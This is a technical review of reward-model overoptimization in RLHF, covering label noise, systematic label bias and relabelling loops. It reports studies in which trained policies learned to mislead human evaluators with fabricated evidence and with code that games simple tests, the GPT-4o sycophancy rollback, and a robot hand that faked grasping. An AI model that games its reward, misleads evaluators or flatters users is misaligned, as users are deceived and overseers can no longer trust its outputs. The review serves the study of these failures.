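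Benchmark results also suggest that random label errors do moderate harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that corrupting 25% of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of labelled response pairs, from 84.3% to 80.4%. That test involved no optimization, so it does not show where true quality would peak.

Removing random mistakes from the labels lets a reward model learn more from the same data, so true reward peaks higher and later in optimization. It doesn't correct the errors that a reward model makes even with perfect labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

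### Labels on the best responses

How much a label helps depends on which responses it compares. The bounds of Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs are fixed in advance. If annotators could choose each pair after seeing the earlier labels, a knockout tournament with M exact comparisons would find the best of M + 1 responses, whereas comparing every pair would find the best of only about √(2M). The tournament does better because it uses its later comparisons on responses that have already won.

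*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that a reward model most needs to be accurate at high scores. The paper measures true quality as a percentile among the starting policy's responses and assumes that the proxy maps each true percentile to a distinct proxy percentile, u. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β then weights each response by e^(u/β). The KL divergence depends only on β, while errors at high proxy scores count exponentially more than errors at low ones. With β = 0.1, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, the top tenth of responses by proxy score already makes up 63% of the optimized policy's output.

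Their formula gives the following rates at which the optimized policy beats the starting policy, for a perfect proxy and for two proxies that reverse the order of part of the range:

| KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Best tenth reversed | Other nine tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 90% | 89% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 92% | 84% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| 4.3 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |

The proxy that ranks only the best tenth correctly does badly at first and then almost catches up with the perfect one. The proxy that reverses only the best tenth would score far higher on overall accuracy, but after doing well at first it peaks near 2.3 nats and declines.

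Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization arises primarily from inaccuracy among high-quality responses, but their formula supports a narrower claim. If the proxy ranks the best tenth of responses in reverse order, even the strongest optimization only lowers the win rate from its peak towards 90%, because the policy ends up producing responses at the 90th percentile. The win rate would fall to that of a random draw only if the proxy reversed the whole upper half or gave top scores to some poor responses. The errors that matter most are those among high-*proxy*-score responses, which need not be good. Labels that only compare excellent responses would not reveal a bad response that the proxy scores highly.

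Their experiments replaced the usual reward model with *rubrics*, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, a smaller model checked which ones a response met, and the reward was the weighted share met. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two responses from other language models and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. The pairs came either from a good model or from a better one, called "great". In the longer procedure, GPT-4.1 refined the rubric four times, each time using the two highest-scoring responses so far. The most diverse version drew its candidates from 16 models.

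The table gives the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences on pairs of stronger and weaker responses, and then the results of training an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

| Rubric | Accuracy, stronger responses | Accuracy, weaker responses | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
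| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Nearly all of the accuracy gain from a single great pair was on the stronger responses, and the policy also improved. The last two rows fit the explanation less well, since the diverse pairs gave the better policy but slightly lower accuracy on the stronger responses. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may have favoured the refined rubrics, though HealthBench shows the same overall trend.

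In longer training runs on medicine and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained on the diverse rubrics kept performing well for much longer but still declined late in training. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "delaying the onset of over-optimization".

An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model benefited much less from labels on excellent responses. When it learned from pairs written by the starting policy, the policy trained against it won 26.8% of comparisons and scored 0.304 on HealthBench. With pairs from a much stronger model, the results fell to 22.4% and 0.280. Using both sets, which doubled the labels, raised the win rate to 30.7% but left HealthBench at 0.303. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing that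 the judge favored. They used only about 5,000 pairs of each kind and note that others have trained such reward models successfully on millions.

### Curating 26 million preference pairs

The largest of these efforts, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public data sets, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on a curated 26 million. Human annotators first verified a small set of labels. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Each of the eight rounds focused on pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. A final automatic stage checked the labels of the remaining millions of pairs against reward models from the first stage.

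In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. Diminishing returns explain only part of this. The bare law predicts a gain of only about 4% when a data set grows from 4 million pairs to 16 million, but curated data continued to help at the same scale. Over the eight rounds, the average benchmark score rose from 70.0 to 72.2 with the original labels and from 71.0 to 79.0 with filtered ones. It reached 83.0 when the researchers also reversed the labels that the checks had rejected. The same process without human guidance reached 74.2.

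Most of this evidence is benchmark accuracy, which cannot show whether curation prevents a decline under optimization. Liu and colleagues point out that higher scores on RewardBench often fail to carry over to other tests. They also measured best-of-n accuracy on five tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy kept rising with n for all their reward models on every task, except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This is direct evidence about true quality, but only for the range of n they tested and for questions with right answers.

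They also trained policies with reinforcement learning but reported only the final scores. A Llama policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning lowered that average to 31.6 with the previous 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and raised it to 40.9 with the new one of the same size. The new reward model was clearly better for this amount of training, but without scores from earlier and later in the runs, nobody can tell whether either policy had passed its peak.

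The human annotators' results suggest that many of the errors that curation corrected were not random. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had written guidelines for each pair and had to check facts with a search engine and run code to test it. Random mistakes would have averaged out over millions of labels anyway, but a convincing false claim can mislead most annotators in the same direction.

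## Labels that are consistently wrong, and gold models that are not the truth

Random label mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate, but a *systematic label error*, which favours some feature of the responses, does not. Suppose that labellers who compare two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these labels, the longer answer scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. The standard error of this difference is 0.20 with 100 comparisons, 0.02 with 10,000 and 0.002 with a million, so more labels only make the reward model learn the mistake more precisely.

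An ensemble does not help either. If each of five members learns from its own 10,000 comparisons, their bonuses for length will typically differ by only 0.02. The mean bonus is still 0.41, and the lowest of the five is 0.38 on average. The variance of the members' scores is about 0.0004, so a penalty for disagreement subtracts almost nothing.

Removing random mistakes from the labels increases the learned bonus for length. If such mistakes reverse a quarter of the labels, the bonus is only 0.20, and cleaning the labels restores the full 0.41. Cleaning does not correct the preference for length, but it is still worthwhile because it also makes real differences in quality clearer.

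Optimization then exaggerates that preference. If the starting policy writes the longer answer half the time, the exact solution for training with a KL penalty of strength β gives the longer answer odds of 1.5^(1/β). The policy writes it 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.1.

This is harmless when the two answers are equally good. But suppose that, beyond some ideal length, each doubling lowers true quality by 0.30 points while the labellers still add 0.41 for length. Each doubling then raises their score by a net 0.11, so they choose the longer, worse answer 53% of the time. With 400 such comparisons, there is about a one in seven chance that most labels favour the shorter answer, in which case the reward model would correctly learn to prefer it. With 10,000 comparisons, there is practically no chance of this.

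### When a label bias changes the policy

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, is the best-known behaviour that such labels may encourage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often left unclear whether sycophancy increased because of the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or both. It traces the effect from biased comparisons through a biased reward model to the policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that the direction of behavioural drift depends on the covariance, under the starting policy, between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward.

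For light optimization, the exact solution with a KL penalty shows why. Let s be the share of the starting policy's responses that endorse the user's view. Weighting every response by e^(r/β) changes this share by approximately

s(1 − s) · (average score of endorsing responses − average score of the others) / β.

So the policy becomes more sycophantic if endorsing responses score higher on average. In the length example, the same formula gives an increase of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.41/β, which is one percentage point at β = 10.

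A bias in the labels does not always produce this drift. When two answers are equally good, labellers may favour the one that agrees with the user, but answers that agree can still score lower on average if they usually contain errors that the labellers notice. The formula also covers only the beginning of optimization. Later changes depend on the covariance across the partly optimized policy's responses, and that covariance may have the opposite sign.

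### The gap between labels and intent

Gao and colleagues distinguish two sources of overoptimization. One is the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, and the other is the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If r is the proxy score, g the quality that the labels express and q true quality, the overstatement is

r − q = (r − g) + (g − q).

The first bracket is the *proxy-to-labels gap*, and the second is the *labels-to-intent gap*. Gao and colleagues' simplest example of the second gap is a labeller who chooses an option that only appears to match the labeller's own intent. In an earlier robotics experiment, a simulated hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it.

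In a gold-model experiment, the gold score supplies the labels and also counts as true quality, so g − q is zero by definition. Gao and colleagues call leaving out this gap between labels and intent the main limitation of their work. The same limitation applies to every later result in which an ensemble or a better data set removed the decline in a gold score. In the earlier example, if a gold model rewarded length as the labellers do, its score would rise by 0.11 with each doubling while true quality fell by 0.30, and a reward model that copied it perfectly would show no overoptimization.

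Either gap can produce the same symptom. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length even if its labellers care only about information. This is a proxy-to-labels error, and training on the labellers' comparisons of short informative answers with long empty ones would correct it. If the labellers like padding, those comparisons would reinforce the bias toward length.

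Like errors in the proxy, a gap between the labels and the intent behind them lowers true quality only if optimization can increase what the labels wrongly reward at the expense of quality. Checking whether this happens requires a measure of quality more reliable than the labels.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgments with known correct answers before and after PPO. They used two tasks:

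- *Reading questions*: For a question from the QuALITY data set, a policy based on Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers and argued for it. Three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answer from a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes.
- *Programming*: A policy based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A solution counted as correct if it passed them all. The 10 evaluators, students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

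Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators did not know which policy had written an output, and they were paid more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a general reward model, which was trained on users' votes between chatbots, and another with a reward model trained to imitate human judgments of answers and arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

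| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares results on the same questions. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

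On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Their comments suggest that the trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and that the trained programming policy wrote tangled code that avoided obvious mistakes. In one case, the trained programming policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original policy's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the official ones.

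Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness, which is the closest they came to testing better labels. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. But on the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing because the reward depended only on the chosen answer.

### How far the experiment represents ordinary training

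Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report serious problems with the setup. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so their scores could reflect whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, and by GPT-4o's assessment 86% to 88% of these extracts did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

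They then repeated the general reward model experiment using Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no gain. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again withheld the passage from the reward model and truncated it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. On the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been truncated and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, a limit that may have encouraged dense code.

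*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers truncate text and that withholding the passage imitates people who have too little time to check a long document. That is a reasonable model of some labelling, but their own evaluators had the passage, and the original paper did not describe the restriction.

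The human results still show that a policy can become more convincing without becoming more correct when its reward cannot detect errors, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, so it is unknown whether people would accept more of the corrected policy's wrong answers.

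Neither experiment shows how a gap between labels and intent affects the peak. Wen and colleagues measured human approval and correctness only before and after training, and they did not compare ordinary labels with expert ones. The Skywork-Reward-V2 project compared ordinary annotators with better-equipped ones, but only by the reward model's benchmark scores. To test the effect properly, researchers would have both kinds of annotators label the same responses, train a reward model on each set of labels, and track correctness as optimization increases. Wen and colleagues add that most research on helping evaluators, for example with written critiques or debates between models, had not tested whether the help works on misleading errors.

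### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

A less controlled example comes from ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, described the mistake as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

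Before OpenAI released the update, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model based on the users' reactions. Those reactions had the same weakness as the new reward signal, which was based on users' ratings. If users like being agreed with, both will favour a sycophantic model, however many users take part.

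OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of each change's effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Chandna and colleagues also warn against treating user ratings as equivalent to hired annotators' labels. Annotators judge other people's conversations, so they have less reason to enjoy the flattery.

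### Noise in the reference

As Afrin and Shihab showed, auditing reward models against another reward model can make independent errors look shared. A short calculation gives the size of this distortion. Let judge j have the error eⱼ, and let the *reference*, which stands in for true quality, equal true quality plus an error η with variance τ². Subtracting the reference from the judge's score gives a measured error of eⱼ − η. If η is unrelated to the judges' errors, then for any two judges

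Cov(eⱼ − η, eₖ − η) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ) + τ².

Every variance and covariance increases by τ², but the disagreement between judges does not change, because η cancels when we subtract one judge's measured error from another's.

The distortion can be large. If five judges have independent errors and the reference is as noisy as each of them, their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the panel will seem to be worth 1.67 independent judges instead of 5. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for four reward models. By the same arithmetic, independent errors could produce that result if the reference's error variance were 1.25 times that of each model. Other studies that used human labels or known answers also found correlated errors, so independence is unlikely here, but the audit alone cannot rule it out.

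A second reference can remove this distortion. If the references have errors η₁ and η₂, one measures a judge against the first and another judge against the second:

Cov(eⱼ − η₁, eₖ − η₂) = Cov(eⱼ, eₖ).

This holds if the two references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. The judges look worse than they are if only the references share an error, and better if the judges share it too. In the earlier case of five judges with a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their mean is 0.6, of which 0.5 comes from shared error. If both references also contain that shared error, it cancels out of the comparison, and the audit measures an error variance of only 0.1.

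Systematic label error creates this problem. If the judges and both references learned from people who like long answers, the audit will not detect the preference for length. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend references that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate reward model. They confirmed the correction only on simulated data.

The two real references were reward models based on Llama and Mistral. Both scored eight responses to each prompt from the same language model, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were true quality plus an unrelated error, the correlation would be positive, apart from sampling noise. The negative correlation therefore suggests that at least one of the models was a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, but we can't tell which without a better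 measure.

Neither reference was fully reliable on mathematics. When at least one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, one reference ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the other 66%. A separate ensemble of DeBERTa reward models, the kind of evaluator that such references are supposed to check, did so 62% of the time.

The choice of reference can also change a conclusion about overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found more of it when PaLM 2 was the judge. A gold model's errors matter less when it also supplies the labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the gold score then measures exactly how far the proxy departs from the labels, even if people would disagree with the gold model's ratings.

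### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers might avoid the labels-to-intent gap by training on mathematics and code. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run tests, and it doesn't favor long or flattering text. Experiments with such checks measure the combined effect of both gaps, so a decline in correctness under best-of-n is a decline in the quality that matters for the task. Wen and colleagues' results support this approach, since training with the correctness reward improved correctness with a much smaller increase in misleading outputs.

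The gap shrinks more when the check covers more of the intent. Their programming reward was itself a check, and the policy learned to pass simple tests without solving more problems. A full set of tests is harder to satisfy by accident, but it still does not measure whether other programmers can read and maintain the code. Similarly, a check on the final answer does not establish that the explanation is sound, as the poor arguments on the reading task showed.

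A check also gives no useful signal when the policy never succeeds. Afrin and Shihab tried to use HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, as one of their references, but their 1.5-billion-parameter model did not pass the tests for any problem. Even on mathematics, where they had exact answers, they had difficulty proving a useful limit on the reward models' errors. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017. They calculated that reducing the allowance to that size would take about 100,000 pairs.

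Many requests have no answer that a program can check. Advice, summaries and conversation depend on judgments of tone, relevance and honesty, and developers still need people to make those judgments or to train the models that make them. Checking parts of a response, such as quotations or calculations, can help, but optimization can still exploit the labellers' errors about the rest.

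## Relabelling the policy's outputs during training

Optimization moves the policy away from the responses that a fixed set of labels covers, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their gold scores to this shift. Developers can counter it by collecting new labels as the policy changes, in a loop:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the new policy.
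3. Ask labellers to choose the better response in each pair.
4. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
5. Return to step 1.

The loop works because optimization makes the reward model's errors common enough to label. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to a kind of bad response that the starting policy writes once in 10,000 times. A data set of 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 responses, has only an 18% chance of including at least one. If training raises the share of such responses to 20%, about 320 of another 1,000 comparisons will pair one with a different kind of response. The reward model can then learn from those labels that these responses are bad.

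### Weekly updates with human labellers

Anthropic used this loop early on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two models. The models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers attributed this gap to a lack of data on high-scoring responses, so they began collecting comparisons from their best current policies and updating the reward models and policies about once a week.

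A controlled experiment tested the effect of fresher labels without increasing their number. It compared two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with identical settings except for their reward models' data. Each reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One set was mostly of responses from early models, while the other was drawn equally from the early models, best-of-n selection and the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

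The later labels were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with 74% of held-out labels on responses from the early models, 70% on those from best-of-n, and 67% on those from the updated policies. Bai and colleagues concluded that better responses are harder to tell apart. They also worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's output less varied, which would limit what new labels could cover, so they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

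Crowdworkers' ratings of the updated policies improved during training, but the reward models still overestimated the improvement. The experiment does not show whether quality would have declined with further training, or how far the updates moved its peak.

### A formula for k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their single-round PPO formula to predict the effect of relabelling. They made two assumptions:

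- *Constant coefficients*: α and β are the same in every round.
- *Additive distance*: the distances d = √KL covered in each round add up to the total distance from the starting policy.

The additive assumption has some support. KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so distance, measured as the square root of KL divergence, grew by roughly equal amounts over equal stretches of training.

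If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and raises the gold score by (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k gains gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Relabelling thus adds βd log k to the gold score at a given distance. It does not change the α term, so by this formula it does not reduce the part of the overstatement that Gao and colleagues attribute to noise.

The new peak lies where the slope, α − β − β log d + β log k, is zero:

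d = k · exp(α/β − 1), R = k · β · exp(α/β − 1).

Both are exactly k times their single-round values, and the peak's distance in nats is k² times as large. Any fixed number of rounds therefore delays the decline but does not prevent it.

The result is different if the number of rounds grows with the distance. Gao and colleagues do not draw this consequence, but it follows from their formula. If a new round begins whenever the policy has moved a further distance s, then k = d/s and

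R(d) = d(α − β log s).

This is a straight line, so the gold score keeps rising if the slope is positive. The slope is positive when s is less than exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the distance to the single-round peak. Each round longer than that lowers the gold score, so repeating such rounds makes the policy steadily worse.

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a single round peaks at d = 2.7. The table gives the gold score after the policy has covered each total distance in equal rounds:

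| Total distance d | KL (nats) | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds | New round every 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.68 (peak) | 1.15 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| 5.4 | 30 | 0.42 | 1.36 (peak) | 2.30 | 1.36 |
| 10.9 | 118 | −1.05 | 0.83 | 2.72 (peak) | 2.72 |
| 21.7 | 473 | −5.87 | −2.10 | 1.67 | 5.44 |

Regular relabelling prevents the gold score from declining only while the relabelling continues. Once labelling stops and the policy trains against the last reward model, the gold score peaks and then falls after the policy has moved another 2.7 units.

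The formula cannot hold for very short rounds. It implies that shorter rounds are always better, because α − β log s grows without limit as s shrinks, but Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain in a normally distributed gold score cannot exceed 1.41d. In the example, the formula would exceed this limit if rounds were shorter than about 0.026. Gao and colleagues expect their law to break down below some minimum distance, and they left it to later research to find that distance and test both assumptions.

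The coefficients cannot stay constant forever either, because responses cannot keep improving without limit. The falling accuracy that Bai and colleagues measured suggests that later rounds may also yield smaller gains. If each round's gain shrank towards zero, true quality would level off, which would still count as prevention. But if α shrank while β stayed the same, true quality would peak earlier in each successive round, and rounds of a fixed length could eventually lower it.

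### Four rounds with a gold model

The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues used this loop, with a gold model labelling pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

- *Preference data*: train the reward model on the latest comparisons only, on all comparisons so far, or on an equal sample from every round that keeps the total at 1,000.
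- *Reward models*: optimize the latest reward model alone, or combine it with the earlier ones.
- *Starting policy*: return to the original policy, continue from the latest one, or start from a point between the latest policy's weights and those it had at the start of its round.

The best design used all the comparisons and restarted from the original policy each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was much smaller. The gains shrank each round, and most designs began to level off after the third.

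Some of this improvement came from having more data, since the fourth reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons and the first on 1,000. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. Fresh labels therefore helped even when their number stayed the same, as Bai and colleagues had found with human labellers. Combining the latest reward model with earlier ones added little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, combining their scores by the mean or worst-case rule worked nearly as well as pooling all the data.

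The small overoptimization that remained after four rounds is consistent with relabelling delaying overoptimization rather than preventing it. Average scores also understated the problem. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. The two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, fastest in the first.

The results depended heavily on the starting policy. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from intermediate weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most strongly still did not recover. Wolf and colleagues partly blame the loss of variety in the policy's output. If a policy writes nearly the same bad response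 every time, comparing its responses gives little information about how to improve.

These results do not refute the k-round formula. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but the best design restarted from the original policy and so did not accumulate distance across rounds. The runs that continued from the last policy had long rounds with almost no KL penalty, which took the first policy far past its peak before its outputs were relabelled. The formula predicts that rounds this long can do more harm than good. A direct test would continue from the latest policy, relabel before each peak, and vary the distance between rounds.

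Wolf and colleagues also explain why theory does not guarantee that the loop converges. A reward model is *performatively stable* if a developer could optimize a policy against it, label that policy's responses, retrain, and get the same reward model back. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. PPO does not satisfy this condition in general, because a small change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal. The loop may still converge, and the stable reward model would then be the best of its kind for the current responses, but it could still be wrong about anything it cannot represent.

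### Searching for overrated responses

In the ordinary loop, the policy finds the reward model's errors by accident. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a separate policy to find them on purpose. This adversarial policy looks for responses that the target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, its reward is

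R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the average score of the starting policy's responses to that prompt, and R₁ − C otherwise.

The constant C is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the adversarial policy gained far more reward by lowering the second score than by raising the first.

They then kept only responses with unusually large disagreement. Each became the rejected response in a new training pair, and the preferred response came from the starting policy and had an above-average score. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data without human labelling, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

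The search also worked against three leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 100% of the pairs found for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The weaknesses were crude and differed between models. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to text without punctuation.

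Bukharin and colleagues report that a policy could train for about three times as many steps against the improved reward model before its quality declined. In an experiment with human preference data, judged by language models and another reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. With a gold model, the best score during training was only slightly higher than before, so the added pairs mainly delayed the decline.

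The method assumes that the second reward model is right when the two disagree, so a good but unusual response can receive a wrong label. The search also misses any response that both reward models overrate, so its failure to find more errors after two rounds does not show that none remained. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

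In the same experiments, disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial responses. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is more useful for finding extreme errors than as an uncertainty penalty throughout training. However, the −0.70 correlation is partly a product of the search for adversarial responses, because the measure of disagreement gives most of its weight to a low score from the second model.

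### Reweighting old labels

New labels are costly, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to adapt the old ones. Their method periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. If π₁ is the starting policy and π the current one, the weight of a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x is

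w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π₁(y₁|x) · π₁(y₂|x)].

*Importance weighting* counts a labelled pair more heavily if its responses have become more probable under the current policy. If one response has become three times as probable and the other twice as probable, the pair counts six times. With unlimited data, this gives the reward model that best fits the labels on the current policy's responses. Ordinary training may not, even with unlimited data, because a reward model that cannot be right everywhere will be most accurate on responses like those it was trained on.

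The old data may contain hardly any responses of the kind that now matter. A policy 10 nats from its starting point typically writes responses that are about 22,000 times as probable as they were at the start, so exact weights would let a few comparisons dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues avoided this by capping the probability ratio at 10 and raising it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 10^0.001, or about 1.002, so the method slightly reduces the influence of pairs that have become very improbable and treats the rest almost equally.

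The gold-model experiments still show a clear improvement. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary PPO and in 73.6% after three stages of the new method, averaged over three seeds. Ordinary PPO stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. In a longer run with one seed, the new method kept improving for about four times as long before levelling off, with a win rate of 68.6% after two stages of 100,000 samples each, 71.7% after three, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

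Most of that gain may not come from the reweighting. Each stage also measures the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. It also resets PPO's optimizer and the network that predicts future scores. The researchers tested these changes separately, with one seed each:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
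| PPO with the resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL penalty alone gave 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the full method gained in two stages. The remaining 1.1 points are less than the usual variation between seeds, which was nearly 3 points in the main experiment. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

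The baseline in these experiments levelled off instead of declining, so its KL penalty probably stopped it before its peak. The results show that a policy can benefit from longer training without new labels, but they are weak evidence that reweighting prevents overoptimization. Ackermann and colleagues note that the correction does not guarantee convergence to the best policy. Reweighting old labels also cannot reveal errors in kinds of responses that the labellers never saw.

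### What repeated labelling costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is already costly with one round of labels, and the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and time-consuming. Every round needs new judgments, and training has to wait for them unless the developer keeps using an outdated reward model. If rounds are spaced at a constant distance, the formula implies that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to d.

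The computation needed to train reward models grows faster than the number of rounds when each model trains on all the data so far. If each round adds the same amount of data, the fourth reward model needs four times as much training as the first, and all four together need ten times as much. Four rounds of a single run with Wolf and colleagues' small models took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, excluding evaluation with the gold model.

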